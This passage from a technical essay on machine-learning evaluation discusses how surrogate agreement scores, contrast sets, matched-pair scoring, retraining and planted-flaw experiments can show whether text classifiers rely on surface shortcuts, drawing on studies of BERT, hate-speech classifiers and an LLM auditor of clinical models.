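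A third group of models followed a cruder rule on new strings, labeling a string valid if it begins with an opening bracket. On familiar strings that rule is right only 75% of the time, and its κ with a perfect classifier is 0.5, so these models could not have been using it there. A surrogate with the first bracket as its only feature would have agreed moderately with them on familiar data and would not have revealed the rule they used on new data. Li and colleagues suspect this rule was left over from an early stage of training.

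Measuring agreement on the new strings solves much of the problem. The counting rule labels all of them valid, so a model that relies on it agrees with it on almost every string, while a model that checks nesting agrees on almost none. This requires no labels, but someone has to know which strings the two rules classify differently. Raw agreement is the right measure here because κ is 0 whenever the surrogate gives every string the same label.

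Li and colleagues also found information in the models' internals that was missing from their predictions on familiar strings. Models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings if some of their attention weights tracked nesting errors on familiar ones. Disabling one common type of this attention made models follow the rule more often, so it could not have been causing them to follow it. A measurement can therefore help predict reliability without identifying its cause, and the same could be true of κ.

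In another study, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report that internal features with a causal role in a language model's behaviour were better at predicting correct answers on unfamiliar inputs than features chosen without regard to cause. Both approaches need access to the model's internals, but a surrogate test does not. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

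### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would train many classifiers on the same task and see whether κ predicts which ones fail on new text. The classifiers should have similar test scores but learn different rules, which is easy to arrange, at least for natural language inference. According to Elangovan and colleagues, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Test accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but accuracy on sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

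Researchers could first fit a word-overlap surrogate to each of 100 such models' predictions on the ordinary test set. If the models with the highest κ did worst on the swapped sentences, the claim would pass a first test. If κ was almost the same for all the models, as it would be for the bracket classifiers, it could not predict how their accuracy on the swapped sentences differs.

A full study should include several tasks and more varied classifiers, since copies of one network may respond similarly to a change of data. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 independent classifiers, and more if many of them are near copies. Researchers should choose the surface features before seeing any predictions and score the surrogates on held-out texts.

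For every task, the study needs several labelled collections from new sources. The accuracy of a label surrogate, fitted to the original labels and applied to each collection, would show whether the surface patterns still track the label there. If the argument behind the claim is right, classifiers with a high κ should lose more accuracy than others on collections where the label surrogate does badly, and little or no more where it still does well. If a high κ predicted equal losses on both kinds of collections, the losses would need another explanation.

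The outcome should be the hit and false-alarm rates for each label, so that a change in how common the labels are is not mistaken for a change in the classifier. The analysis should compare forecasts of those rates from the original test score alone with forecasts from the test score and κ together. Labelling the new texts would take most of the work, because fine-tuning a hundred BERT-sized models and fitting a small tree to each takes little compute. The same few thousand labelled texts per collection could be used to test every classifier in the study.

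## What the score cannot show, and the experiments that can

A study of many classifiers could show how well κ predicts failure on average, but a tester usually has one classifier and wants to know whether it relies on a pattern. κ alone can wrongly suggest that it does or that it doesn't, so the tester has to change the texts or the training data and see how this affects the predictions.

### Why a low κ does not clear a classifier

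A surrogate misses patterns that are individually rare, as well as those nobody listed. Suppose a classifier has learned 1,000 words, each of which appears in 0.1% of texts and determines the label whenever it appears. Together, these words could determine every prediction. A decision tree of depth four can check for at most 15 of them, so even with the best choice of words it covers only 1.5% of the texts. κ would be close to zero even though the classifier uses only surface patterns.

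BERT uses some rare patterns. One of the ten that Ravuru and Srivastava tested is a clash of absolute terms, such as "every" in one sentence and "never" in the other. It occurs in only 1.6% of the contradictions in the training data, yet editing it out lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by an average of 10 percentage points. Because the pattern is so rare, leaving it out of a surrogate would hardly affect κ.

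### Why a high κ does not convict it

A surface pattern can also correlate with the meaning that the classifier actually uses. In an invented set of 400 protein pairs, the surrogate's only rule is to predict "phosphorylation" if a span of at most eight words contains both names. One classifier uses the meaning of the sentence and is always right. Another uses only the distance between the names, but measures it in characters, so it disagrees with the surrogate when the words are unusually long or short. The counts below are the same for both classifiers, although the individual pairs in each count differ.

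| Classifier's label | Names within eight words | Names farther apart |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorylation | 180 | 20 |
| Negative | 20 | 180 |

Each classifier agrees with the surrogate on 360 of the 400 pairs, so κ is 0.80 for both. True labels would help a little in distinguishing them. If the distance classifier's disagreements with the surrogate are unrelated to the correct label, its accuracy is 82%, but a classifier that uses meaning imperfectly could also reach that accuracy.

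Edited texts separate the two at once.

| Text | Distance classifier | Meaning classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AKT1 phosphorylates NR3C1. | Phosphorylation | Phosphorylation |
| AKT1, which the team had purified from cultured human cells, phosphorylates NR3C1. | Negative | Phosphorylation |
| The team used cultured human cells and found that AKT1 phosphorylates NR3C1. | Phosphorylation | Phosphorylation |
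| AKT1 never phosphorylates NR3C1. | Phosphorylation | Negative |

The second text lengthens the span and leaves the relation unchanged. The third, a control, adds the same number of words outside the span, in case the classifier is only reacting to sentence length. The fourth removes the relation and adds only one word to the span.

Real classifiers will fall somewhere in between. If inserting words between the names changed 70 of the 180 close positive predictions, and inserting them elsewhere changed 10, distance would account for roughly 60 of the 180, or a third.

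*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) gives a real example of a pattern that is correlated with something else. It tested four language models from Chinese developers as hate-speech classifiers on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences about seven groups. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. A surrogate with the group's name as a feature would have detected this difference. But 8 of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups. Among sentences that were identical except for the group's name, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8), so much of the apparent effect of the name came from the rest of the sentence.

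### Changing the pattern and keeping the meaning

In the same study, Wang and Song used this kind of edit to look for hateful statements that the models missed. HateCheck repeats 325 hateful templates for all seven groups, changing only the group's name. For each template, they took a model's error on one group (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise) and subtracted its average error on the other six. A model that misses the statement about women and catches the other six scores 1 for women on that template. If it also misses three of the others, it scores 0.5.

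All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless statements) above 0.95. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced these gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

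Swapping one word produces natural sentences, but someone still has to judge whether the correct label stays the same. Many of the missed statements had forms like "I really can't stand women like you", which Hy4 Preview described as dislike of an individual. Under HateCheck's definition, the statement is hateful whichever group it names. But people may hear "women like you" and "Muslims like you" differently. If they do, the edit changed more than a surface pattern.

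Removing other patterns, such as word overlap, requires rewriting the sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o to make their edits, a program to confirm that the pattern was gone, and a second language model to check the right answer. For each of the nine patterns that BERT relied on, the edits lowered its probability for the associated label by an average of between 6.7 and 15.0 percentage points, and the drop was largest for word overlap. RoBERTa, which has the same design but more pre-training, relied on only six of the ten patterns. A label surrogate would not have shown this difference, because both networks learned from the same data.

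These edits isolate a pattern less well than changing a name does. When a person checked 50 of the inference edits, 45 had kept the right answer under a strict reading. If the other 10% had changed it, a perfect classifier's probability for the old label would have dropped from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on those examples. The average would then fall by up to 10 points even if the classifier didn't rely on the pattern. The true contribution is probably smaller, because the five failures were borderline cases such as "never" becoming "rarely". RoBERTa's predictions also hardly changed after the edits for three of the patterns that affected BERT, so those edits cannot have changed the meaning much. This comparison can't rule out changes in meaning for the six patterns that affected both networks. The edits also often removed several patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect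 of one pattern.

Negative results also need careful interpretation. The tenth pattern pairs "always" or a similar word in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest statistical link to a label, but it failed the test for both networks. The average fall was 7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that passed. The researchers had only 27 distinct examples with this pattern, which gave them about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw in BERT, so BERT may well use the pattern.

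The results for film reviews are easier to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava removed opinion words such as "excellent" while keeping the reviewer's opinion, and BERT's probabilities moved by less than one percentage point on average. None of the 13 word patterns they could test passed. Naive Bayes would depend heavily on such words and could agree with BERT on many reviews, but BERT could evidently identify the opinion without those particular words. They tested only one trained copy of BERT for each of two datasets.

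Studies of relation extraction have tended to edit the names. *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (2024) describes 12 test sets that replace one or both names and keep the stated relation. *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals* (2024) takes the facts a model extracted correctly and measures how often the model is still right after such a replacement. These edits test whether a model relies on who or what the names refer to. To test whether BioBERT relies on distance, a researcher could lengthen the spans in the 24 test pairs it labelled positive and shorten them in the 29 true cases it missed. If it does, it should label some of the first group negative and some of the second group positive.

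### Changing the meaning and keeping the pattern

The opposite edit changes the correct label and leaves the pattern in place. A classifier that follows the pattern then gives both versions the same label. If there are only two labels, it is right about exactly one version, so its accuracies on the original and edited texts add up to 100%.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues made such edits for ten datasets. Researchers who knew each task well made small edits to examples from the test set, usually so that the right answer changed. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The researchers did not look at a model's predictions while editing, to avoid collecting that model's failures. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

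The table shows three of the datasets. Perspectrum asks whether a statement supports or opposes a claim.

| Dataset | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on edited texts | Contrast sets with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Perspectrum | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ yes-or-no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

People found the edited reviews about as easy as the originals, correctly labelling 94.3% of a sample of originals and 93.9% of the edited versions. BERT's two accuracies on film reviews add up to 178%, far above the 100% expected of a classifier that relies only on surface patterns, so it responded to most of the changes in meaning. Its accuracy still fell by almost ten points on the edited reviews, compared with less than one point for people.

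Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but never confirm that a model has learned the task, since nobody can write every possible edit. A classifier that only counts words could also pass some of the edits. One edit that reversed the sentiment of a film review replaced "promising" with "perfect" and "copious" with "hilarious", and a Naive Bayes surrogate might change its label too. The tester should therefore run the surrogate on the original and edited texts and keep only the pairs for which its prediction stays the same. A classifier that labels both texts in such a pair correctly must disagree with the surrogate on one of them.

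Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built this property into their data. They began with 500 comments in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, labelled for misogyny. Someone had replaced the offensive words with placeholders, and the rule "misogynistic if there is a placeholder" labelled every comment correctly. Any perfect classifier would therefore have had a κ of 1 with that rule, however it worked. Their replacement dataset contains 163 pairs of comments. In 72 of these pairs, one comment uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns the use of the same slur. Labelling every comment that contains a slur as misogynistic would now be right for exactly half of them. The new comments come from templates, so scores on them are weak evidence of accuracy on real conversations.

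### Scoring matched pairs

Elangovan and colleagues suggest counting a prediction as correct only if the classifier also labels an edited version of the text correctly. They adapted the idea from clinical research, where matching makes the treated and untreated groups alike in other respects.

| Original | Edited partner | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| The movie is good. (wrong) | The movie is bad. (right) | 0 |
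| The flower is pretty. (right) | The flowers are pretty. (wrong) | 0 |
| Tom did a great job. (right) | Jack did a great job. (right) | 1 |

The classifier gets four of the six single answers right (67%), but only one of the three pairs (33%). Scoring by pairs is stricter because it stops a classifier from getting credit for calling everything negative, which would make it right about "The movie is bad" for the wrong reason.

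Some of the fall is automatic, however. A classifier that is right on two thirds of the originals and two thirds of their partners would get 44% of the pairs right if its errors were independent. Wang and Song examined this effect in 2,438 pairs of film reviews, each made up of an original and a version that crowd workers had edited to reverse its sentiment. DeepSeek Flash was right on 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions. It got 87.7% of the pairs right, compared with the 87.9% expected if its errors were independent. In all their comparisons, the pair score was within 0.8 points of the value expected from independent errors, and they conclude that the pair score adds little to the two separate accuracies.

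That conclusion follows partly from the accuracies themselves. A model with accuracies of 95.5% and 92.0% must get at least 87.5% of the pairs right, because its errors affect at most 12.5% of them. Even if every error on an edited review came from repeating the original label, the pair score would have been only 0.4 points lower than if the errors were independent. For an accurate classifier, the pair score therefore adds little to the accuracy on edited texts.

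Pair scores can be more revealing when accuracy is lower. On the Hinglish comments, a logistic regression had an accuracy of 84.7% but got 71.2% of the pairs right, and a model with six hand-picked cues had an accuracy of 82.5% but got 58.9% of the pairs right. Some of that difference may come from the 90 harmless comments that have no partner, which count towards accuracy but not the pair score.

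When an edit should not change the label, it is useful to check whether a classifier makes errors on the same texts before and after the edit. Wang and Song paired statements with misspelled versions and found that Hy4 Preview tended to misclassify the same statements in both spellings, with a correlation of 0.55 between the errors. This suggests that it was following a consistent rule rather than making random errors.

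### Retraining without the pattern

Testing a trained classifier on edited texts shows what it responds to. To find out whether a correlation in the training data caused its mistakes, a researcher can weaken the correlation, retrain the classifier, and test both versions on texts where the pattern points to the wrong label.

Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on comments from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. BERT tends to treat mentions of some identities as a sign of toxicity. For each pattern that had passed their editing test, they selected equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without the pattern. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities. Accuracy in the worst of these 16 groups rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

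The same treatment of the last layer did not help on natural language inference, where a different method worked better. This method trains BERT alongside a small model that sees only the patterns, so BERT gains little by learning what the patterns already predict. The method also gives more weight to examples in which pattern and label conflict. The small model is in effect a label surrogate. On HANS, a test set in which shared words are a misleading cue, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by at most 1.2 points.

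As a check, the researchers rebalanced film reviews on the opinion words that had passed the editing test. Accuracy barely changed, from 92.1% to 91.9%. If rebalancing had helped regardless of the pattern chosen, the gains on the other tasks would have been weaker evidence.

Retraining produces a new classifier, so it gives only indirect evidence about the old one. Rebalancing also discards examples and can disturb other correlations, and either effect might account for a gain. Results also vary by chance between training runs. The HANS result is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained varied far more than that on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. A convincing experiment would train perhaps 20 copies on the original data and 20 on a rebalanced set of the same size.

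### Planting a known flaw

The surrogate test itself also needs to be tested on classifiers whose faults are known in advance. Researchers usually plant a fault in some classifiers, hide which ones have it, and count how often the test finds the fault and how often it raises a false alarm on a clean classifier.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* reports a November 2026 experiment of this kind on tabular data. The researchers trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using records from a large clinical trial. They made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients by 1.0 in log-odds, one reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and one had an implausible jump of 1.0 at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times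 each. It could send invented patients to a model and see only the predictions. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, although it asked for problems of these three kinds. A program judged the answers by rules the researchers had fixed beforehand.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). All three misses were on the same model, the one with the smallest reversed effect. Repeated audits of a model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 flaws, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. A script the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

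GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, so a reported problem was almost no evidence of a planted flaw. The program could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of them failed. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to meet the threshold, while 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find at all.

The order of the list was much more useful. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 audits of flawed models. On clean models, the first item passed the check in only 6 of 24 audits. A user who checked only the first item would have caught nearly every flaw with far fewer false alarms.

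The audits also produced surrogates that matched the models' log-odds with an average R² of 0.976. An analyst's surrogate reached 0.959 with 42 terms, while GPT-6 Astra's typically had 128, too many to read at a glance. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had an average R² of at least 0.923 for every model, flawed or clean, so a high R² could not have identified the flawed ones. The auditor had to look at what the model did with each input and know enough medicine to recognise a mistake.

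### Planted shortcuts in text

The closest equivalent for text classifiers is an experiment in *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024), whose method resembles a global surrogate that finds its own features. It searches the training texts for word sequences that often occur with a particular predicted label. It then inserts each sequence into other texts for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain, and keeps the sequence if the classifier's average probability for that label exceeds 0.7.

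To test the method, they added meaningless phrases such as "ike hurricane october precipitation" to the training texts of four datasets. Each phrase appeared in 20% or 80% of the texts, and 60% or 90% of those texts had the same label. At 80% and 90%, the method found the planted phrases in every dataset except SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences. Strengthening a phrase's link with the label made it easier to find than adding it to more texts did.

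This experiment measured how many planted phrases the method found, so it gives no false-alarm rate comparable to the one in the clinical audit. The inserted sequences also produce text that no reviewer would write, such as "general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking". A classifier may treat the same words differently in ordinary prose.

Earlier work planted single tokens to test methods that highlight the influential words in a text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) reports that how a method was configured could strongly affect whether it ranked the planted tokens first. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* objects that such studies use only extreme shortcuts. A diagnostic that finds a phrase with a 90% link to one label may miss the weaker correlations that occur by accident.

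The surrogate test of Elangovan and colleagues could go through a similar trial. Researchers would build two kinds of training set from the same protein abstracts. In the first, related proteins would usually be close together and unrelated ones far apart. In the second, distance would be the same for both labels. They would train 20 classifiers on each kind. Since a network may not learn a planted cue, they would then lengthen the text between some protein pairs to confirm that the first 20 classifiers had learned to use distance. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes another useful check, a test set in which the planted cue always points to the wrong label.

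A tester who did not know which classifiers were which would then fit the surrogates, with features chosen in advance, to predictions on a common set of abstracts. The clean classifiers would provide a reference value for κ on that task, which has been missing so far. If the tester raised an alarm only when κ exceeded the highest value among the 20 clean classifiers, a further clean classifier would trigger it about one time in 21. The detection rate would be the share of planted classifiers above that threshold. Repeating the trial with weaker links between distance and label would show how strong a shortcut has to be for the surrogate to detect it. Some classifiers should also have a planted cue that none of the surrogate's features can express, to measure how often a low κ would lead the tester to wrongly judge them clean.
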